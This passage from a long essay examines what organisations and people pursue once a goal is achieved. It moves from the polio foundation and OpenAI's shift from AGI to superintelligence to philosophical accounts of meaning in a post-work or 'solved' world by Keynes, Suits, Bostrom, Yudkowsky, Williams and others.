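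Clear success is rare, so there are few cases to study. The best example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt set up in 1938 to fight polio. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how its leaders prepared for victory. In 1951, when Jonas Salk was starting work on a vaccine, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors and said, "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He invited a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about what came next.

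In 1954 the pollster Gallup surveyed 2,000 members of the public for Glasser, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed another 1,000 along with 234 local leaders. Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One was that the problem should threaten people of every class and region, so that the foundation could keep collecting small gifts from millions of donors. He and his colleagues rejected old age partly because it suggested welfare, and mental illness partly because they had little for volunteers to do. They settled on arthritis and birth defects, which crippled children as polio did.

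The polio vaccine was announced to be effective in April 1955. TIME's *After Polio, What?* reported that two years later Chief Justice Earl Warren said the foundation had effectively conquered polio and was "within arm's length" of making it extinct. Conquering polio in America is a different goal from eradicating it worldwide, which health workers are still trying to do. If the foundation had adopted worldwide eradication as its goal, O'Connor's successors would not have needed another cause.

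In 1958 the foundation dropped polio from its name and declared itself a "flexible force" that could take on new health problems as they arose. This did not win over the public, and by 1959 local chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. In 1960 O'Connor ended the patient-care programme, and many volunteers left. Donations did not rise again until 1965, after the foundation had handed its arthritis work to another charity and concentrated on birth defects. It later took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes.

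Baghdady and Maddock blame much of the trouble on a mission that was too broad and abstract. But donations had reached $64 million in 1954, and income was down to $35 million by the year of the announcement, so much of the fall came before the new mission. O'Connor noted that income had declined in step with polio. Donors had been paying for a goal that could be completed, and they stopped when they thought it had been. A vaguer goal can't be completed, but it is harder to raise money for, and the foundation recovered only once it had a specific cause again.

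In 1957 Sills predicted that the foundation would adjust successfully because its volunteers had already made it more than a polio charity. Ten years later he judged that events had proved him right. The foundation did survive, but calling the adjustment successful overlooks a hard decade. Adjusted for inflation, its 2008 revenue of $244 million was about the same as in 1958 and roughly half its 1954 peak.

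Some people think the March of Dimes should have closed once it had fulfilled its mission. The Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal* uses it as the main example in arguing that managers should disband an institution at that point and resist the temptation to do good in areas where other institutions are stronger. The argument fits the charity's work on arthritis, since an arthritis charity already existed and the two quarrelled in public over the territory. But it doesn't fit the work on birth defects, because Glasser had looked for problems that national agencies were neglecting, and families at the time often hid affected children.

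Closing would also have ended the foundation's help for people already paralysed by polio, who still needed care after the vaccine arrived. TIME's *Medicine* column reported in 1958 that the foundation had raised $560 million in 20 years and spent $34 million, or 6%, on the research that led to the vaccine and other advances. Much of the rest had gone on caring for patients and training health workers.

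In 1961 President Kennedy set NASA the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the decade was out. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at over 4% in 1966, three years before the landing, and fell to about 1% by the mid-1970s. A planning group proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle and a mission to Mars, but President Nixon approved only the shuttle, which was meant to serve the station. NASA also cancelled the last planned Moon landings. The agency itself was never in much danger, because the 1958 law that created it gave it the open-ended purpose of expanding knowledge of space.

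Other organisations do disband. Sills mentions the Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which dissolved once the American Revolution had achieved their anti-British aims. In 1865, with abolition nearly complete, William Lloyd Garrison wanted to wind up the American Anti-Slavery Society. Wendell Phillips replied that freed people still needed the vote, and the society carried on until 1870, when the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race. Phillips had a good case that legal abolition was only part of the society's purpose, and its closure once the amendment passed counts against any accusation that he invented a new goal to keep it going.

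### From general AI to superintelligence

AI companies have changed their stated goals too. In December 2024 Sam Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", with "a long continuation" between it and superintelligence. The following month he wrote in a post, *Reflections*, that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", as TIME reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2024 that the company's long-term aim was general intelligence, and by the summer of 2025 he had reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs.

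Altman announced only that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, not that AGI existed. He therefore changed the goal before reaching it, much as O'Connor started planning four years before his vaccine was ready. OpenAI did not come close to declaring success until September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters there that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

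A cynic would explain this as self-preservation. A company that has raised vast sums to build AGI can't easily tell investors and staff that the job is done, so it needs a further goal, as Blau's theory predicts. Siegler tends toward this view and calls AGI a marketing term. The contract partly supports him, because for years OpenAI had a commercial reason to be careful about declaring AGI, and Brockman spoke freely once that reason had gone. Rivalry could also explain some of it, since a laboratory that aims only at AGI may find it harder to recruit when another claims to be aiming at superintelligence.

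Superintelligence, or what it might bring, may have been the aim all along. Altman was writing about superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, although he then described it as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI has also hoped for much the same results from AGI and superintelligence. Its earlier statement, quoted in TIME, said that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the economy and help to discover new scientific knowledge. *Reflections* promises abundance and faster discovery from superintelligence. If AGI was only ever a means to these results, and turns out not to be enough, looking for a stronger means is no more suspicious than Phillips asking for the vote.

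Both explanations could be true at once, as they were at the polio foundation. Its leaders decided to carry on before they picked a new disease, which looks like self-preservation. O'Connor said it would be "a criminal disservice" to throw away so capable an organisation. The argument is reasonable, but almost any large organisation could make it. In 1964 he gave up the arthritis programme because he thought a single charity would do the work better, which is stronger evidence of his motives.

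OpenAI has not faced a comparable test, but its 2018 charter describes one. In it, OpenAI promises that if another careful project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing and help that project. It also says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to succeed. That mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so OpenAI can fairly say that it would still have work to do after AGI is built. But the mission gives a much clearer reason to spread the benefits of AGI than to build something more powerful.

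## What is left to do when every practical problem is solved

Spreading the benefits of AGI is itself a task that people could finish. If they did, everyone would be healthy, safe and rich, and machines would keep things that way. Nearly a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes worried about what people would do all day in a milder version of that world.

### Keynes's permanent problem

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during a slump, Keynes (1930) predicted that people in progressive countries would be four to eight times better off in a hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He thought that without major wars or a large rise in population, humanity could solve, or nearly solve, its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence.

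The prospect of ending the struggle for subsistence alarmed Keynes as well as pleasing him. He believed that nature had fitted people for that struggle, and that they would lose their traditional purpose when it ended. They would then face their "permanent problem", which was how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He thought most of the idle rich had already failed at this. He expected a general nervous breakdown like the one he saw among prosperous wives who no longer had to cook or mend and could find nothing more amusing to do. He quoted the epitaph of a charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing for ever while others in heaven did the singing. He added that only the singers would find such a life tolerable, and that few people can sing.

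Keynes proposed sharing out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week as a stopgap. In the longer run, he hoped people would become less "purposive", his word for caring more about the remote results of an action than about the action itself. His example was a man who doesn't love his cat, only his cat's kittens, and in truth only the kittens' kittens. Setiya makes much the same complaint about people who live for completable goals. But Keynes thought it would still be reasonable to be purposive in helping others after people no longer needed to strive for themselves.

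Keynes was about right on income but wrong on hours. Incomes in Britain and the United States are now within or close to the range he predicted, yet full-time employees still work well over thirty hours a week. Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), guesses that people work perhaps 25% less than they did, and concludes that "greed has triumphed over sloth". Keynes himself had given the reason when he separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from the desire to be superior to the neighbours, which may have no limit. For example, economic growth cannot satisfy two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world.

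That reason won't protect anyone's job from AI, though. A person who wants a longer yacht may still be unable to earn the money for it if machines do all paid work better and more cheaply.

### Only games remain

The philosopher Bernard Suits went further in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue whose hero is the idle grasshopper from Aesop's fable. He thinks the best life is one of play, so he starves in winter rather than work.

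Much of the book defends a definition of games, which golf illustrates. A golfer's goal, getting a ball into a hole, can be described without mentioning golf. The rules forbid efficient ways of doing this, such as carrying the ball there, and allow only a less efficient one. Golfers accept these rules just because there would be no golf without them. Suits also gave a shorter definition, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Mitchell says in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that this is often all that later writers on games take from him.

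Suits then imagined a Utopia where machines supply every good on request, and ruled out activities one by one. Nobody has to work, and nobody can do good deeds because there are no wrongs to put right. He ruled out art because he thought it depended on human hopes and troubles, and research because people already know everything. Any remaining activity has to be worth doing for itself, but it also has to involve some effort, or people would have nothing to engage them. Games meet both conditions because players invent the difficulty.

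He allowed that some Utopians might still want to build houses or make discoveries, and that they could do so by ignoring the machine-made houses or refusing to look up the answers. But they would then be playing a game, like someone who does a crossword without looking at the solution.

Suits rules out other activities too quickly. Talking with a friend, listening to music and lying in the sun aren't games, and none of them requires an evil to overcome. His argument comes closer to showing that games would be the only kind of *striving* left. That is still a large claim, but it doesn't have to be a forecast. Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort, in *Utopia and the meaning of life*, treat his Utopia as a way to contrast a life ruled by usefulness with one ruled by play.

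Suits himself ended with a doubt. In the Grasshopper's vision, the builders and researchers decide that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually they outlaw the machines. In an earlier dream, the Grasshopper meets people who are playing games without knowing it, and each of them vanishes once convinced of this.

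Chess players have faced a small version of this problem since Deep Blue's victory in 1997 showed that a machine could find better moves. Burke (2026), in *What if Everything Goes Right?*, notes that people still play chess widely, but that professionals now have to study the engines' moves, so top-level chess has largely become the art of imitating a machine. Although the game has lost some originality, its players still have lives outside games to go back to, which Suits's Utopians would not.

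### Bostrom's ladder

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) is about a "solved world" where superintelligence has arrived safely and people govern it well. Bostrom calls the problem people face after solving all the others "the problem of utopia" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia*). On an earlier page about the book, he asks what a racing greyhound would do with the mechanical lure if it caught it.

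He arranges utopias in order of how much they leave for people to do. The oldest kind merely has better laws and customs. Above it come four more:

| Utopia | What has changed | What people can still usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Post-scarcity | Everyone has plenty | Paid work, if production still depends on it |
| Post-work | Machines do nearly all paid work | Look after themselves, their homes and their families |
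| Post-instrumental | Machines do those things better too | Almost nothing, as a means to something else |
| Plastic | People can also reshape their bodies and minds at will | Almost nothing, but they can choose not to mind |

Very rich people already live at the second of these stages. The blogger Daniel Smith points out that Bill Gates doesn't have to work, but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In the post-instrumental condition, which Bostrom connects with technological maturity, even those chores would be unnecessary. He allows for exceptions at the post-work stage, suggesting in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025) that people might still want a human priest, prostitute or politician even if a machine could perform identically.

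Bostrom calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers this a relatively superficial problem that a culture could solve by teaching people to enjoy leisure. In deep redundancy, leisure loses its point too.

Someone who loses her job to a machine can get fitter by running every morning instead of twice a week. Under deep redundancy, tiny robots condition her muscles while she sleeps. She may still enjoy running, but it does no more for her health than staying in bed. Studying a language might also become unnecessary if a machine could write the language straight into the brain. Bostrom expects that to come very late, because the machine would have to read and interpret up to trillions of connections between nerve cells, then alter them without damaging what was already there.

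Parenthood is a harder case. In a post-work world, parents would have more time for their children, but an AI might be more patient than any parent, teach better and never be too tired to comfort a child at three in the morning. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom as writing that you might then be slightly harming your child "whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

Bostrom answers that a relationship between two particular people has a value that replacing one of them would destroy, even if nobody noticed the switch. This is plausible for a ten-year-old and her father. It helps less with a newborn, who has barely begun a relationship with anyone, because the question is then whether to start one. The argument also gives a stronger reason to keep the relationship than to keep doing the tasks of parenting. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* uses an AI nanny to illustrate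 how much of what people think they do for its own sake is really done for a result. But a parent who handed over all the feeding, teaching and comforting might have little relationship left with the child.

### Five layers of defence

Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. If it disappeared, people might collapse into what he calls "pleasure blobs". To see whether they would, he starts with an empty life and adds one good thing at a time. Matched roughly with the losses, his five layers are:

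| What people lose | What could answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The satisfaction of meeting needs | Pleasure | Lasting bliss, produced safely in the brain |
| Things that occupy the mind | Rich experience | Contemplating beauty or a deep truth |
| A reason to be active | Activity for its own sake | Dancing |
| Goals to strive for | Artificial purpose | Climbing Everest without taking a helicopter |
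| Being needed by somebody | Social and cultural ties | Keeping up a family tradition |

He defends the first layer, pleasure, more warmly than most philosophers would. He suspects that many people who dismiss it, picturing a drug addict on a dirty mattress, would change their minds if they could sample what a mature technology had to offer. Pleasure may even be the most important item on the list. The second layer gives the pleasure an object, as in religious traditions where heaven consists of contemplating God.

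Artificial purpose is what Suits calls a game. A Utopian could have any result instantly, so the goal has to restrict the means, as in reaching a summit on foot.

The last layer is for people who object that such goals are fake. If Anna wants Ben to sing to her, and Ben wants Anna to have what she wants, then Ben has a reason to sing that no machine can take over. Bostrom admits that the two-person case is contrived but thinks subtler versions are everywhere. For example, a community would not keep its tradition going if robots performed its rituals. Spencer Greenberg, interviewing him, gave the example of a wedding speech, where the couple wanted their friend to think about them, however good the AI's draft was.

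Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, sees the layers as solutions for people with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating. He finds the arrangements for giving a friend a purpose "a little gimmicky", and he doubts two of Bostrom's mainstays, sport and religion. Sport depends on not knowing who will win, but a full understanding of genes and training could predict how much each weightlifter would lift. Religion might not survive a superintelligence that worked out which faith, if any, was true. Worship would be pointless if none were true, and churchgoing would feel like paying taxes if one were.

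His point about sport is stronger for spectators than for players, since people enjoy solving a crossword even though its answer is already known. He likes Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where utopia doesn't apply and a climber who falls really dies. Such zones would make the danger real, but the climb still wouldn't be necessary, and someone would have to decide whether to rescue a climber who fell into a crevasse and changed his mind.

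Bostrom also expects people to notice reasons they now overlook. He thinks poverty, illness and injustice hide "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving a day a beautiful shape, as the sun hides the stars. The idea is attractive, but he can't say how many such values there are. People who already have few pressing needs should also be able to see some of them now, yet Keynes thought most of the rich in 1930 had not.

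### Whether the world would stay solved

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, thinks people needn't worry about running out of things to strive for. Evolution requires only that some lineages reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits responsible. Once a single AI system copies itself faster than its copies die out, its descendants will multiply until they run short of energy and space. Anyone who wants to turn a mountain into candy will have to compete with ten thousand other superintelligences that want to use the same mountain. The competition could be friendly, since evolution often rewards cooperation, but Schwitzgebel guesses that any world without competition would be unstable.

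This race would restore the need for effort, though mainly for those with a chance of winning. An unenhanced person would be almost useless in a contest between superintelligences. The race would also restore purpose by bringing scarcity back, so the argument is more a prediction that nobody will get a utopia than a defence of one. A government with the powers of lock-in might prevent the race from starting.

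Others doubt that the people in such a world would resemble Bostrom's readers. Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, complains that the book is about what "leftist academics in rich Western societies" would want, and says little about honour, conquest or having descendants as numerous as the stars. Arena Magazine's reviewer thinks that humans would choose to change, and that a plastic utopia would mostly house other kinds of being. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, argues instead that people who survive and stay human "won't be all that different", so it is possible to imagine what they might do there even if nobody can see past Vinge's wall.

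Chapman's claim is conditional, so Hanson could accept it and still deny that people will stay human for long. But his objection doesn't settle the question, because someone deciding today whether to work towards such a future has only present-day values to judge it by.

### Novelty, challenge and growing minds

In January 2009 Yudkowsky finished a series of essays he called Fun Theory. He asked how much fun the universe has room for, and whether people who lived indefinitely would run out of it.

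He thought that in a good future, technology would replace dull challenges with better ones rather than remove challenges altogether. People buy a computer game to play it, and few would pay for a button that took them straight to the victory screen.

Yudkowsky valued novelty just as much. *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the few qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. Boredom is selective, in that people don't tire of breathing or of living under the same laws of physics, but they ought to tire of replaying one level of Super Mario Brothers forever. An efficient machine without boredom might try various activities, find the one that scored highest, and repeat it indefinitely. Yudkowsky also wanted novelty to be deep, because someone who has learned a general method for solving Rubik's cubes gains very little from solving another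 thousand.

Even a small memory has so many possible states that a mind could easily avoid repetition, but a counter can do that too, so it isn't enough to make an existence desirable. The supply of things worth understanding for the first time might still run out. Yudkowsky's solution was for minds to grow. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet it makes mathematics, novels and chess possible, so he expected each increase in intelligence to reveal new fun faster than anyone could use it up.

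He cited the Busy Beaver numbers as evidence that the supply of puzzles is endless. Each number is the longest time that a computer program of a given length can run before it stops, and finding successive numbers keeps requiring new insights. Like Gödel's theorem, this guarantees that there will always be another puzzle, though the puzzles might not be fun and the later ones might be very ugly.

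Yudkowsky also had a response to deep redundancy. He disliked futures in which people live beside vastly greater minds, even kind ones, because people would become minor characters in their own history. He would rather have a superintelligence work like a change in the laws of nature, making the world safer in general but leaving people to steer their own lives. Unlike Bostrom, who looks for something people can do after the machine has done everything, Yudkowsky would have the machine leave some things for people to do. It would be monstrous for a machine that could cure a sick child to leave the job to human doctors so that they would feel useful, so the difficulty is deciding which things to leave.

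### Williams on the tedium of living for ever

Growing for ever also raises the question of who enjoys the result, which Vinge described with his tape loop. The philosopher Bernard Williams had made a more careful argument in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), named after a play by Karel Čapek. As the philosopher John Danaher retells it in *Would Immortality Be Desirable?* (2012), Elina Makropulos is 42 when her father gives her an elixir that lets her live another 300 years without ageing. When the time is up, she could take it again, but she is so bored that she chooses to die.

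Williams thought her boredom was no accident. People have some desires only on the assumption that they will be alive, such as the desire not to be hungry next week. Other desires, which he called categorical, give them a reason to be alive at all, such as the desire to finish a book or see a daughter grow up. He argued that an endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it remains the same person and the life connects with what she wants now. If her character stays fixed, everything that could matter to someone of that character will eventually have happened. If her character keeps changing, she may never be bored, but she has no particular reason today to want the future of someone with quite different concerns.

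Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin note that Williams claimed endless life would *necessarily* be unappealing to creatures like us. A claim that strong fails if even one such life could be attractive. Fischer's main reply, which he first made in the 1990s, is that some pleasures can be repeated. Nobody wants to climb the same mountain twice just to prove it possible, but food, sex, music and prayer can be as good as ever after a suitable interval. Bostrom makes the same point about tea, suggesting that a person's 162,330th cup, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be no worse than one drunk a century earlier.

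A defender of Williams could accept that tea stays enjoyable but deny that anyone lives for it. That seems too demanding a standard for a reason to live. Plenty of retired people have many pleasant days and don't regard having few ambitions left as a reason to die.

The other half of the dilemma weakens if the person doesn't have to choose eternity all at once. Imagine a woman who, on every birthday, wants another fifty years for reasons she has at the time. Her interests at 900 may mean nothing to the woman she was at 30, but she never lives for the sake of a stranger or has a reason to stop.

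Gorman argues that even the best version of Williams's argument supports only a weaker conclusion: some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That would be a terrible bet if they could never choose to die, but it looks far less reckless if they could. Elina, for example, got 300 extra years and then declined the second dose.

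### Being bored and not being needed

In a plastic utopia nobody would have to be bored, because people could edit the feeling out. But Williams thought boredom could work almost like a perception, through which a person notices that her relation to her surroundings has become poor. If so, removing boredom would take away the warning without fixing the problem.

Bostrom's example comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, and The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* also highlights it. Peer, a character who exists as software, has altered his mind to love carving table legs. He has made 162,329 of them, which is presumably where Bostrom got the number for his cup of tea. Peer is blissfully absorbed but his life is still dull, which illustrates Bostrom's point that technology can abolish boredom without abolishing boringness.

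Not being needed is a different problem from boredom. A parent reading the same picture book aloud for the fortieth time is needed but bored, while a gifted amateur pianist might be fascinated all day and of no use to anyone. The unhappy wives Keynes described had both problems, and curing one would not necessarily have cured the other. An engineer could in principle remove boredom by changing a person's state of mind, but this would not change whether anything in the world outside her depends on her.

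The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, describes fits of dread, about once a week, at the prospect of everyone losing their job. A pill might stop the fits, but it wouldn't resolve what he is worried about. Lederman recalls growing up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well, and feeling that nothing was left to explore. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott got there a month later. Scott's journey took at least as much courage, but there was nothing left at the pole for him to be the first to find.

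### Whether effort has to make a difference

The dispute over Bostrom's utopia is about whether a meaningful life requires effort that changes something. In Hammerton's summary, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that such a life involves being oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which deeply redundant people couldn't do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has now, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. In his own theory, meaning comes from a purpose that takes up much of a person's life and reaches beyond it, and a person can have such a purpose by producing value or by loving it.

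Hammerton considers this theory plausible but complains that Bostrom never defends it against its rivals. Bostrom's fallback is that enough pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. Agatonović (2025) argues that meaning and value in human life are closely tied to work, through which people have traditionally realised themselves, so a thought experiment that removes work also removes what it was meant to study. This claim is hard to believe of children, pensioners and most aristocrats in history if he means paid work, but it is much more plausible if "work" covers any effort that benefits someone.

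"Making a difference" is also ambiguous, since it can mean doing good or doing good that would not otherwise have been done. A nurse who comforts a patient has done some good, even if a colleague would have done it equally well in her absence. Most people are already replaceable in this way, and they don't usually conclude that their work is meaningless. Similarly, a Utopian who cooks for friends has fed them, even if a machine would otherwise have cooked. Cases like Bostrom's parent are harder because doing the job personally makes the result worse, so the person needs some other reason to do it.

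Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia*, accepts that human obsolescence is imminent and calls it "an opportunity for optimism". He compares two responses. People could merge with machines to stay useful, or they could give up on being useful and devote themselves to games and worlds of their own making, which he calls the virtual utopia. He prefers the second. He argues that when a machine produces a result, nobody can take credit for it, a problem he calls the achievement gap. The rules of a game make the outcome depend on the player's own skill, so a win at chess is a real achievement even though a computer could have played better. The friendships and courage that people show in games are real too. Since people want different things, they could also build many worlds instead of agreeing on one.

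*Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* agrees with Danaher about the gap but rejects game-like worlds as the way to fill it. On this view, life without paid work loses certain sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough in other ways.

Danaher's answer works well for people who want to be good at something, but not for those who want to be useful, as Suits's house-builders did when they outlawed the machines. Bostrom's last layer is more promising for them, because if a person wants her brother at her wedding, no one else can take his place. But it works only as long as people keep wanting one another. Greenberg told Bostrom that one of his friends still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, though she doesn't feel that way about all her friends. He found this a little frightening and wondered whether she would still prefer him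 next year.

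## Aiming at a direction or an intermediate state

Bostrom and Danaher start with a finished world and ask what people could do in it. Some futurists think nobody should aim at a finished world. If they can name something else to aim at, they may never have to explain what comes after a finished world.

### Improvement without a destination

Max More, who told Vinge to expect a surge instead of a singularity, had been working on an alternative since the late 1980s. In *Principles of Extropy* (2003), he uses "extropy" as a metaphor for how much intelligence, order, vitality and drive for improvement a living thing or organisation has. His first principle is perpetual progress, which means removing one political, biological or psychological limit after another. He originally called this principle "boundless expansion", but recalls in *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress* that some people thought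 the name sounded like a wish to "pave over everything in the universe".

More rejects utopias because they are static. He proposes "extropia" instead, a set of "ever-receding stretch goals for society" that by definition nobody can reach. He expected energy and materials from space to sustain growth, but those are limited too, so perpetual progress would eventually have to mean progress in things like understanding.

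Kevin Kelly, who thinks the singularity will always seem near, also dislikes utopias. In *Protopia*, a post on The Technium, he says he has never found one he would want to live in. He instead expects "protopia", a state that is slightly better than the day before. Big Think calls it "a direction, not a destiny" and gives the example of a world that improves by 1% a year. At that rate, the world would be twice as good after 70 years and 145 times as good after 500, although it is unclear what "145 times as good" would mean.

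Kelly also writes in his post that protopia contains as many new problems as new benefits, which makes it hard to see why it is an improvement. In an interview that Haldar quotes in *Technium*, Kelly says *almost* as many. Even then, if a year's inventions solve 100 problems and create 99, life gets better only if the new problems are no worse than the old ones, and one of the 99 might be an engineered plague. Kelly has argued elsewhere that every invention also gives people new choices, and that this makes the overall effect positive.

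In a protopia, the answer to "and then what?" is that new technology keeps creating problems to fix. In a technologically mature civilisation, few new problems would arise this way, and people would have to find other things to improve.

### Growth as its own justification

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology and markets to develop as fast as possible. Its case, as Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) put it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, runs roughly as follows:

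1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing useful energy and using it up. Life and intelligence are examples.
2. Capitalism is a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources towards whatever makes civilisation grow.
3. Such systems adapt faster when their parts vary more, and central control reduces variation.
4. People should therefore help the process along and not try to steer it from above.

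Beff Jezos (the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord support the third step with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it. If two equally large economies grow by 1% and 3% a year, their combined growth rate starts at 2% and reaches about 2.75% after a century, because the faster economy makes up more and more of the total. The combined rate can never pass 3% unless something new appears, so Jezos and bayeslord are right that continued adaptation needs fresh variation. But the process selects whatever grows fastest, which may not be what is most valuable, since a chain of casinos can outgrow a chain of libraries.

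The inference from physics to advice is even weaker. The notes refer to following "the will of the universe". One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients to feed younger living things. A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* calls this reasoning the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good from the fact that it happens. According to the same commenter, supporters answer that fighting the universe is pointless, but that would make helping it pointless too.

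E/acc also has a destination of sorts. In their notes, Jezos and bayeslord describe it as faith in the process of adaptation, combined with an effort to hasten its "asymptotic limit", which they call the technocapital singularity. An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches without reaching. A horizontal asymptote is a ceiling, as on a logistic curve, while a vertical one marks a date at which the curve goes to infinity, as on a hyperbola. They don't say which kind they mean, but neither describes a process that simply continues.

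### Comparing one step with the next

Max More, Kevin Kelly and the effective accelerationists (e/acc) all need a standard for what counts as better. For More it is greater intelligence and longer lives, for Kelly it is more choices, and for e/acc it is more captured energy. Anyone with a standard can ask what the world would look like if it scored as highly as possible, and that world seems like a destination.

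The usual reply is that people can rank two options without knowing the best one. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen points out that people can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest in the world. Similarly, a town's residents can know that clean water is better than cholera without a theory of the perfect town.

Karl Popper built an approach to politics on this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought reformers should fight the worst existing evils one at a time, which he called piecemeal social engineering. People agree more easily about evils such as hunger than about ideals, and small reforms are easier to reverse when they go wrong. A ruler rebuilding society from a blueprint has to silence complaints for years to finish, and so does not hear about mistakes. More borrows the idea, writing that social engineering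 "should be piecemeal" and voluntary.

Popper's method gives reformers plenty to do, but it has gaps. One is that a series of improvements can go round in a circle. Suppose a town is divided into three equal groups, which rank spending on hospitals, parks and schools like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospitals | Parks | Schools |
| 2 | Parks | Schools | Hospitals |
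| 3 | Schools | Hospitals | Parks |

If the town favours hospitals, two of the three groups would rather it favoured schools. Once it favours schools, two of the three would rather it favoured parks, and after that two of the three want hospitals again. A large majority considers each change an improvement, yet the town ends up where it started. A single consistent standard would prevent this, but people would have to agree on one.

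William MacAskill raises another difficulty in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He expects the arrival of superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and thinks a rule of fixing the most urgent one first won't settle whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he compares piecemeal reform to a hill-climbing algorithm, which takes any small step up but never goes down to reach a higher hill. For example, if a society rates 5 out of 10, and one path leads to 6 and then 7 while another leads to 4 and then 9, a reformer who accepts only improvements will stop at 7.

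Popper could fairly answer that nobody knows where the 9 is, and that people who were sure they knew have done terrible harm. But his method of trial and error is harder to defend when a mistake can't be undone. It works for bus timetables because a town can replace a bad one, but a civilisation may not survive a bad first attempt at superintelligence.

### Rules for many utopias

The philosopher Robert Nozick avoided naming a best society in a different way. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) distinguishes two kinds of principle about who should own what. Under end-state principles, whether a distribution is just depends only on its pattern, such as whether everyone has an equal share. Under historical principles, a distribution is just if it arose through fair steps from a fair beginning, whatever its pattern.

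Nozick's example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Money is first distributed in whatever way seems ideal. A million fans then each pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, and he ends up with $250,000. The distribution no longer fits the ideal pattern, though nobody did anything wrong. Nozick concludes that no pattern lasts unless somebody keeps interfering with what people freely choose to do.

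This is a good argument against any futurist who wants to reach an exact arrangement and keep it there. It is weaker against looser end-states. A society could make sure nobody is poor by taxing Chamberlain once a year, without forbidding anyone to watch him. Ticket sales also don't interfere with a goal such as a world without disease.

In the last part of the book, Nozick describes a framework in which many communities pursue their own utopias. He thought that no single society could be best for all of Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Picasso. A community may be as strict as it likes with its members, but it must let them leave and may not impose its way of life on outsiders. Each community can therefore answer "and then what?" for itself, and monks may answer it differently from surfers.

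Someone still has to stop the stricter communities from conquering the others or preventing their own members from leaving. Nozick gave this job to a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. The state would have to be stronger than any community and last as long as the framework did, so the framework is a lasting condition. In effect, it locks in a few rules and leaves everything else open. That is much less worrying than locking in a whole way of life, but a bad rule about, say, who counts as a person would be locked in too.

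The right to leave might also stop protecting people. Nozick saw that children may grow up without learning about other communities. Advanced technology could make this problem far worse, because a community that can design its members could create people who never want to leave.

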